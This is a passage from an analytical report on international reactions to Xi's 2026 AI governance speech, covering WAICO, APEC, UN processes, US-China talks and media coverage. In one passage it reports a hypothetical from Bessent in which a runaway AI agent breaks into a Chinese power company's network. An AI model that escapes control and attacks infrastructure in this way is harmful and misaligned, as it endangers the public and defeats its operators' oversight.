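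| Action plan on AI ethics | "Joint guidance" of the industry ministry and "relevant parties" | Ethical oversight from design to use | None named |
| Initiative on AI agents | The internet regulator (CAC) and other organisations | Common standards so that agents can work together | No, it invites others to take part |

The Chair's Statement looks most like an international agreement. In the full text in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), paragraphs begin with phrases such as "The Conference recognized" and "We should". But the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is dated 17 July, the day before governments held their High-Level Meeting. Delegates therefore can't have negotiated the text at that meeting, though China may have shown some of them a draft beforehand.

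In the statement, the hosts added several ideas that Xi had left out. They suggested international trade rules for AI, asked countries to recognise one another's technical standards, and called for crisis management "on a global scale". They also dropped his complaint about overstretching national security. The closest they came to it was a request for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries, which is easier for countries friendly to Washington to accept. On open source, they asked governments to respect the "independent choices" of companies, so a developer could keep its model closed without going against the statement.

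The NDRC's plan is closer to a programme of work. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight areas as data, computing power, open-source ecosystems, applications, talent, rules, safety governance and AI for the common good. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the plan does not name WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The plan and WAICO's work do overlap a good deal. If Trivium is right, a Chinese ministry drew up WAICO's priorities before its members had met to choose them.

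According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the industry ministry wrote its ethics plan within the framework of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The plan itself is not a UN document. It asks countries to act "in light of their national conditions", which leaves each government to decide how much to do. The ministry also promised, among other things, to encourage the open release of tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy or reduce bias.

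The CAC's initiative deals with a newer problem. Suppose a Chinese traveller uses an AI agent to book a room through a Thai hotel's agent. Each agent has to establish who the other is acting for, the two need a common message format, and the traveller's data has to cross a border lawfully. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* reports that the regulator proposed common methods of identification, technical interfaces and communication rules, along with shared infrastructure that would not tie users to one company. It also proposed technical, financial and training support for developing countries.

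Johanna Costigan noted in the DigiChina collection that the initiative also has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". That section may conflict with the aim of common standards. A common system for identifying agents would make fraudulent ones easier to trace, but it could also help a government trace the person using an agent, and countries disagree about when that is acceptable.

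### What APEC members accepted a week later

On 24 July China hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu. APEC has 21 member economies, including the United States, Japan and Australia, and works by consensus. The forum's statement (APEC, 2026) is therefore better evidence of what other governments would accept than the Shanghai documents are.

It includes some of Xi's requests. The members welcomed capacity-building and encouraged one another to support open-source models, but only those with "strong security assurance", and with respect for data protection and intellectual property. They also praised "market-oriented" policies and promised to work on easing the flow of data across borders, two subjects Xi had not raised.

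China obtained a statement that the United States could accept, but it leaves out the most distinctively Chinese parts of Xi's message. It does not mention WAICO, the Global South, a role for the UN or the misuse of national security. It also does not mention human control, although that seems an easy point for Beijing and Washington to agree on. The members' firmest commitment was to hold more policy discussions on AI at meetings of an APEC working group.

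### The UN's own track

The UN had started its own process before Xi spoke. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, there were more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Shanghai's High-Level Meeting drew at most about half as many countries, since its official total of around 80 includes international organisations.

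The Geneva session did not produce an agreement either. The two chairs' summary of the discussion records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries, and on those subjects it is close to what China wanted. It also lists the protection of human rights as a recurring theme, a phrase that does not appear in the Shanghai Chair's Statement. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

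The UN's other new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its preliminary report just before the Geneva meeting. The panel does not negotiate, but researchers and officials can use its findings to argue for rules. At a Tsinghua University forum during the Shanghai conference, the scholar Xue Lan cited the report and the Geneva meeting to argue that countries no longer need to debate whether to govern AI, only how. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), published by the university's I-AIIG, records that several UN agencies supported the forum and that Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme, gave the keynote. This suggests that UN officials were willing to work with the Chinese hosts, at least on aid and training.

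China supports both UN bodies and named them in the Chair's Statement. It gives up little by doing so, since neither body has power over Chinese companies. The United States has been hostile. In February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, while 117 voted in favour. The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in India, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Washington evidently objects less to shared principles than to any institution that might enforce them. Kratsios's delegation still signed the summit's statement, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, after the United States had refused to sign the previous year's.

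### Fu Cong's briefing in New York

On 31 July Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, held a briefing at UN headquarters on the results of the Shanghai conference. Representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations attended, according to Xinhua's *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026). That total again combines countries and organisations, and Xinhua did not list them.

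Fu's main task was to reassure the UN about WAICO. He said the organisation would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work by focusing on capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications (China Daily, 2026). "We see the UN as the main channel and the main platform," he said. His list leaves out WAICO's role in coordinating rules and technical standards, which is the part of its work most likely to overlap with the UN's.

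When asked about regulation, Fu said that too much would "stifle innovation", but that giving companies free rein would expose societies to AI's dangers. Chinese officials describe the same balance at home. Fu did not say which international rules China would accept.

Amandeep Gill, the secretary-general's envoy on technology, called the conference a "significant step forward" in making capacity-building an international priority, and hoped that WAICO would work closely with the UN. But he also said that "the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". Fu and Gill could agree on nearly all of this because neither had to say what would happen if WAICO and the UN recommended different standards.

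Diplomats from developing countries were more specific about what they needed. Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said most African countries were held back by a lack of access to computing power, rather than a lack of ambition or talent. He welcomed the "undertakings given in Shanghai" on computing infrastructure. Xi had not promised any computing power, so Jeres probably meant the NDRC's plan or WAICO's agreement. The plan refers to more inclusive computing services, but Xinhua's summaries of it give no quantity, price or date. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said developing countries needed the data, models and tools to build their own AI, as well as access to finished products.

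Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel, also spoke about attending the conference. Panel members serve as independent experts, so his appearance does not mean the panel endorsed WAICO.

Neither Chinese report of the briefing mentions that WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) had stated two weeks earlier. The reports also do not record any proposal for a formal agreement between WAICO and the UN, or any explanation of who would pay for the help speakers requested.

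### From the May summit to talks in New York

Chinese officials announced a government dialogue on AI with the United States after Trump visited Beijing in May, but gave no date. Several days later, the United States had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump did tell reporters that the two sides had discussed working together on AI safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed controls on chip exports, the subject of Xi's main complaint two months later.

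Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was unusually frank about why Washington was willing to talk. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead in AI. He expected to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". This is a clear example of the solo performance that Xi warned about in July.

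China and the United States were still planning their talks when Xi spoke. Four days later, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September and that Bessent would lead the American side, but that the agenda was not settled (Quartz, 2026). The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model, but neither government called off the talks.

A Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer, who represented the United States, in New York on 20 September, when the UN General Assembly had just begun its autumn session there. The talks were bilateral and separate from the Assembly's programme, unlike the AI initiatives that Chinese leaders had launched at UN meetings in the two previous Septembers. They were mostly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but only one sentence about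 it in the text. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

### A channel for AI incidents

Xi then travelled to Washington for a state visit, where he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House account reported in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

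The name is misleading because researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its preferred term for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. The name therefore doesn't show that they had decided to discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

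In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For example, if an American company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But this would work only if the company noticed the problem and told its government, and the government was willing to admit it to a rival. In his reported remarks, Bessent did not define a serious incident or say how quickly one side must tell the other.

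He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". This is close to what Xi had asked for in Shanghai, but more specific than anything in his speech. But Washington's interest was limited. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

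### Shenzhen

China hosted the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, which brought Xi and Trump together for the third time in 2026. The meeting came days after Washington's new rule on remote computing, which China's foreign ministry had condemned.

Xi was much milder in public. He promised business leaders that China would cut tariffs and reform its rules and standards, but did not mention export controls or the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group thought it was still clear that China wanted to look like a partner in technology, in contrast to a more restrictive Washington (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*). Xi was hosting Trump, who was arriving that evening, so he had good reason to leave the harsher language to his spokesmen.

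The next day Xi told the other leaders that APEC's members were "like passengers riding the same boat" and asked them to keep trade and technology open. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump, in his own short remarks, promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Trump thus rejected the idea of global AI rules in front of Xi, at a meeting in China, four months after Xi had asked for them.

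Trump was more open to cooperation between the two governments. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi asked him to coordinate on preventing AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails without explaining what they were. The Chinese government had good reason to publicise a safety agreement with Washington, so its silence makes that report doubtful.

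| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Agreed, with talks held on 20 September |
| Channel for serious incidents | Agreed in September, according to the White House and Bessent |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent said he expected it |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported by one outlet and absent from the Chinese account |
| Limits on chip exports | No agreement, and tighter American rules in November |
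| Global rules for AI | Requested by Xi and opposed by Trump |

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised exchange by November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The governments had agreed that a joint board would arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but they had announced nothing comparable on AI. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

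## How was the speech received in China, the West and the developing world?

Chinese and foreign news outlets quoted many of the same lines from Xi's speech on 17 July, but Chinese state media presented the speech as an offer of shared benefit, while most foreign agencies quickly turned to China's rivalry with the United States. Foreign governments said much less about the speech than journalists did, and the leaders who praised China most warmly were Xi's guests.

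### The first day's news

Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), published at 13:47, summarised the four points in Xi's order. Beijing Review reprinted a second Xinhua report under an equally neutral headline, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) opened with the line about the solo and the symphony, then turned to praise for the speech. Foreign agencies mentioned the United States much earlier in their reports.

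| Report | Opening subject | First reference to the United States | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | Xi's four points | None | WAICO, the three promises, the solo and the symphony |
| Global Times | The symphony of cooperation | Near the end, in a comparison of model downloads | American export controls |
| AP, by Ng and Chan | AI governance as a global effort | Third sentence, on American-led restrictions | Human control of AI, cultural diversity |
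| AFP, in The Jakarta Post | No country should dominate AI | Second sentence, on Chinese models catching up | The three promises, "historical injustice", cultural diversity |
| DW, by Vaid | Global cooperation | Summary above the article, on challenging "US dominance" | The number of training places, the weather-warning system, cultural diversity |

In its short report, Xinhua said Xi opposed "overstretching" national security but didn't indicate whom he might be accusing. It published Xi's *Full text* (2026) in English about four hours later, so it wasn't hiding the rest of the speech.

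AFP's story, as published in The Jakarta Post, does not mention that Xi promised ASEAN an AI centre and developing countries 5,000 training places. Both promises were relevant to Indonesian readers, because Indonesia belongs to ASEAN and had signed the WAICO agreement the day before. A DW photo caption wrongly says Xi wanted to avoid China suffering new historical injustices, although the article correctly connects the phrase with developing countries.

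Headlines were often sharper than the reports beneath them. The American broadcaster PBS ran AP's story under a headline saying Xi "chides U.S. for its curbs on tech sharing", though he had named no country. Fortune (2026) ran nearly the same text under a headline about an "AI olive branch", while the headline from WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, was about American curbs squeezing China's access to technology. Reuters described Xi as "challenging US dominance", and bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) called the speech "yet another direct blow" to American leadership.

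The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba, gave both subjects prominence. Its report opened with the warning about injustice and the call to support the Global South, then described Trump's attack on China in the second paragraph.

The foreign reports included context that Xi had left out and that readers needed to understand his complaint about security. But that context took space from his offers to poorer countries, which AFP left out entirely. AP quoted his objection to "overstretching" but omitted the request just before it to keep AI under human control, so its readers learned that he wanted to limit security measures without learning that he had also called for them.

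### How much of the praise came from abroad?

Global Times reported "positive responses from domestic and foreign enterprises and experts". Its article quotes two foreigners, only one of whom discusses China's message. Luigi Gambardella said AI should be "a bridge between countries, not a new dividing line". He is president of ChinaEU, a Brussels association that promotes digital business between China and Europe. The other, an unnamed BMW representative, praised the humanoid robots and the low cost of Chinese models.

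Some of the domestic praise came from people with a commercial interest. Xu Li, head of the AI company SenseTime, said Xi's remarks had "deeply inspired" him and that his company wanted to take its products to more countries. SenseTime has been on the US Entity List since 2019, which Global Times does not mention.

The newspaper's editorial the next day, *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), offered even weaker evidence. It claimed that "the enthusiastic applause at the venue testifies to the world's embrace" of Chinese ideas, but guests normally applaud a head of state who has invited them. The editorial also appeared as a press release on foreign websites, including that of the Australian news agency AAP. AAP stated that it had no part in creating the release, so its appearance there doesn't show that Australian editors found it persuasive.

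The foreign ministry used a similar method. A reporter from The Paper, a state-owned Shanghai news site, told spokesman Lin Jian that "many believe" China was breaking a Western technological monopoly and asked him to comment. The reporter did not say who believed this. Lin called the conference "a great success", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Global Times cited a March report from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, that found Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. The downloads show demand for the technology, but they came before the speech and don't show that the people downloading the models agree with Xi about governance.

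### What the guests said in their own texts

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the four visiting speakers had "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". UN Secretary-General António Guterres's own text, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), only partly supports this. Guterres thanked China for its leadership and called its open-source strategy "an enormous global success". He also warned against repeating "the historical injustices of the past", a phrase very close to Xi's, in new technologies.

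But Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". UN News' *Guterres* (2026) put this point in its headline, with "powers" in place of countries and companies. Xi had objected to a solo by one country, whereas Guterres's "handful" can include China, which holds far more computing power than any country except the United States. Guterres also told the conference that every nation needed a seat at the table and that governments had already built the table, meaning the UN's dialogue in Geneva rather than WAICO.

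Several of his requests went beyond Xi's:

- Governments should protect human rights, and people should make every life-and-death decision.
- Developers should prove that an AI system is safe before anyone gives it to a child.
- Major AI companies should disclose their full environmental footprint and run their systems on renewable energy by 2030.
- Countries should support a UN network of training centres, for which more than 20 governments, including China's, had nominated institutions, and a planned Global Fund for AI.

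The Chinese ministry's joint summary of the guests' remarks includes none of these. Global Times reported that Guterres, in his private meeting with Xi, promised to work with China to oppose "unilateralism, protectionism, and hegemonic bullying", a promise that was not in his speech. He may have said something similar in private, but the wording is standard in Chinese diplomacy.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was the most effusive. He called Xi "a great leader of historic scale", according to his office's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). He then asked for Kazakhstan to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office. He also proposed common standards for testing AI systems, a permanent expert forum on regulation and a "digital bridge" for trade with China. "No country should remain only a consumer of Artificial Intelligence,"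 he said, setting a higher standard for Chinese help than Xi had.

Kazakhstan had joined the American-led Pax Silica three weeks earlier, so Tokayev's praise was probably a courtesy to a powerful neighbour and part of a negotiation rather than a choice of sides.

Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, also combined praise with his own agenda. *Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs joins the Thai delegation* (2026), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says he commended China's leadership in AI and asked for cooperation against online scams. *Thai PM Calls for 3 AI Governance Principles at World AI Conference* (2026), from Thailand's Public Relations Department, highlights his warning that AI must not become another battleground for geopolitical competition, which could apply to Beijing as much as to Washington.

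Anutin had reasons to be polite. His trip included an official visit to Beijing and the opening of a Thai investment office in Chengdu, according to Khaosod English's *Anutin heads to China seeking AI investment, talks with Xi* (2026). But Thailand did not sign the WAICO agreement. The reaction of Cambodia's Hun Manet is harder to judge because the Chinese summary doesn't attribute any sentence to him alone.

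The next day, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that most institutions could not keep up with the "breakneck pace" of AI. Xi raised a similar worry in the Chinese version of his question about governance, but the official English translation softened it.

### Washington answered the organisation, not the speech

The US government appears to have made no public reply to the speech. ICAS (2026), a bulletin from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, lists Xi's address among the month's main events between the two countries but includes no American response to it. The next AI item from the White House on the list is the accusation against Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. Americans following the news that day were more likely to read about Trump's claims of election interference. The Philadelphia Inquirer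 (2026) reported that Beijing rejected the claims but responded with restraint to protect a thaw in relations.

Washington's general view was already clear. In February, a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that China's "vision for AI governance seeks to enable authoritarian repression", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI and said that adoption "cannot lead to a brighter future" under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Officials therefore had little need to answer Xi point by point, and the coming talks and state visit gave them a reason to avoid doing so.

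Congress seems to have been quiet about the speech too. Its China specialists had focused on the copying of American AI models. In April, John Moolenaar called on the government and companies to work together to stop it, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). Early in July, a bipartisan delegation from a commission that advises Congress visited China, and ICAS reports that major technology companies there declined to meet it. The refusal fit awkwardly with the openness Xi later promoted in his speech, and the commission's vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, called it "a data point".

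A stronger American reaction came in August, in a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the letter warned that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter did not mention China, but American officials had been alarmed that Kazakhstan, alone among known members, had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

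In January, Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, said he did not want a "purity test" for its members because the United States would "quickly run out of friends". Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) contrasts that assurance with the draft letter. In early September, the magazine wrote that Washington was still preparing the letter. The State Department declined to comment on it, according to Outlook Business' *China or US?*.

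Lin Jian replied for China on 19 August that each country had the right to choose partners according to its "national conditions and development needs" (ChinaTechNews, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). The American draft made this reply easier, since Xi had asked countries to cooperate but not to leave any American group. Ian Bremmer, a political risk consultant, considers Pax Silica good and overdue. But in *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (Bremmer, 2026), he doubts that governments should bet on Trump's policies when those "might not have staying power".

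American conservative commentators were blunter than the government. The New York Sun's *China Bids for Global AI Leadership With Breakthrough Model, Third World Outreach* said "Communist China's president" was posing as the champion of developing countries. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) complained that China had put "World" in its organisation's name but "left out the United States". The complaint is unfair because China had publicly invited all countries to join.

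### How other governments and newspapers responded

There is little public record of European governments responding to the speech, so their choice of partners is better evidence of their views. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at its summit on 25 and 26 June. At the UN meeting in Geneva ten days before Xi spoke, the EU's representative called for an independent scientific basis for AI policy and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU therefore shared some of Xi's stated worries but preferred to discuss them at the UN.

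In Russia, Kommersant's *Шанхайская симфония* ("Shanghai Symphony", 2026) took its title from Xi's metaphor. Although Russia had signed the WAICO agreement, the article led with the planned talks between Washington and Beijing and described China as seeking influence over global rules.

Latin American governments were divided before the speech. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama also joined Pax Silica in June, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed China's agreement in July. Xi's promise of a centre for Latin America had to compete with practical projects from the American group. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, with a first trial at Panama's ports and customs offices.

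In Africa, Botswana Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* [sic] (2026) reprinted Xinhua's report almost word for word. The government owns the newspaper, but Botswana did not sign the WAICO agreement in July, so the article is poor evidence of support. South Africa did sign. When the American draft letter became public, the South African technology site TechCentral reported that the country was not among the recipients.

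Oman Observer's *AI development can't be a solo performance by a single country* (2026) printed long extracts from the speech without comment. India's PTI news agency opened its report with Xi's contrast between a solo and a symphony, followed by his warning about AI's "staggering speed". PTI's account was fairly neutral, even though India belongs to Pax Silica and had stayed out of WAICO, the main institution in the speech.

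These articles show which text reached readers, but not what readers thought of it. Newspapers with few foreign correspondents often reprint agency copy, so readers in Botswana got Beijing's summary and readers in Indonesia got one from a French agency. There appears to be no published opinion poll about the speech from any country.

The best sign that Xi had chosen a subject governments cared about came from the UN, which collected more than 1,500 written submissions on AI governance before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, Tanner and colleagues report, while most other groups put safety first. The consultation preceded the speech and was not about China, but it suggests that an offer of training and technology would interest governments whoever made it, and that researchers and campaigners would find the speech thin on safety.

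### The Chinese scholars' case

Chinese scholars defended the speech with several arguments. In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* (2026), an essay for Beijing Review, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argues that a small group should not dictate the rules for AI, because AI is a product of collective human ingenuity and affects every country. Jiang concludes that the world needs a broadly representative framework with a central role for the UN, and that WAICO can provide a permanent forum for cooperation.

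Many Western diplomats would accept the first half of that argument. Its case for WAICO is weaker, because the UN's own dialogue already includes all 193 member states, while WAICO had 38 founding members by November. A separate organisation makes more sense for running projects, which is how Chinese officials now describe WAICO.

Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University, told Global Times that China was offering "low-cost, replicable technological pathways" that would help poorer countries enter the AI era. The newspaper also used Song to answer The Economist, which had called China's open-source AI a "trap". Song replied that China's AI development was people-centred and had produced many experiences that others could copy. This supports the claim that the technology is useful, but does not address the danger that countries could be trapped by depending on one supplier.

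Zeng Yi, whom Global Times identified as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, said China has three institutional advantages: it can mobilise resources nationally to advance technology and rules together, it puts people first, and it involves officials, universities and companies in governance. China's early rules on chatbots and deepfakes partly support the first claim, but the country still has no AI law and does not require tests of what its most capable models can do.

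The Global Times editorial stated a historical argument that Xi had only implied. It said that the steam engine and railways brought wealth to the West, while colonial powers plundered Asia, Africa and Latin America. It concluded that a new technology should be judged by "who reaps the benefits and who defines the rules". That test is reasonable, but China has to pass it too, and the editorial treats Chinese models as proof that China has done so.

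Xu Liping, who studies Southeast Asia at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that Thailand and Cambodia's interest in working with China reflected the wishes of most ASEAN members. Most of the bloc, though not Thailand, had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, which gives the claim some support.

The scholars' agreement with one another is weak evidence of how widely Chinese specialists share their views, because Chinese state media do not publish academics who think the general secretary's speech was mistaken. Readers can still judge the arguments on their merits.

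### Outside analysts' verdicts

George Chen of The Asia Group, who was at the conference, told AP that the speech could be seen as a signal that China can be a reliable partner for the developing world. "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology," he said. Washington's restrictions on foreign access to American models made that message timely. But China's partners will judge its reliability by whether the training, centres and weather systems arrive, and by whether Beijing keeps its own models available.

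Kristy Loke, writing in Asia Society's collection on the conference, treats openness as China's "strategic narrative". That helps explain why Xi could praise open source without promising any particular model. ICAS put more weight on safety, saying that Xi "leaned hard into AI's safety risks" while supporting open-source collaboration. It also said that Beijing's support for open models conflicts with its security goals.

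Reuters portrayed Xi as the leader of a new AI order, though he was claiming leadership over the rules and distribution of AI while China was second in the technology itself. In AFP's report, Poe Zhao of the publication Hello China Tech said the United States "retains a clear lead" in advanced chips, computing infrastructure and the most expensive kind of model development, with China as its closest competitor.

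Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, is the most sceptical about China's principles but also among those who take their appeal most seriously. She writes that Beijing was openly recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest", and that its offer of protection from exclusion would appeal to those countries. But she thinks nothing in the documents would convince anyone that China would put diversity and equality before its political preferences, and she uses Taiwan's own language model as a test case. She adds that China's claim to be a developing country is harder to sustain as its power grows.

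Chen and Costigan could both be right. A government that wants flood warnings or cheap software may find China a dependable supplier for years, because neither involves anything Beijing considers political. Costigan's doubt would matter only if that government wanted something Beijing opposed, such as a language model from Taiwan.
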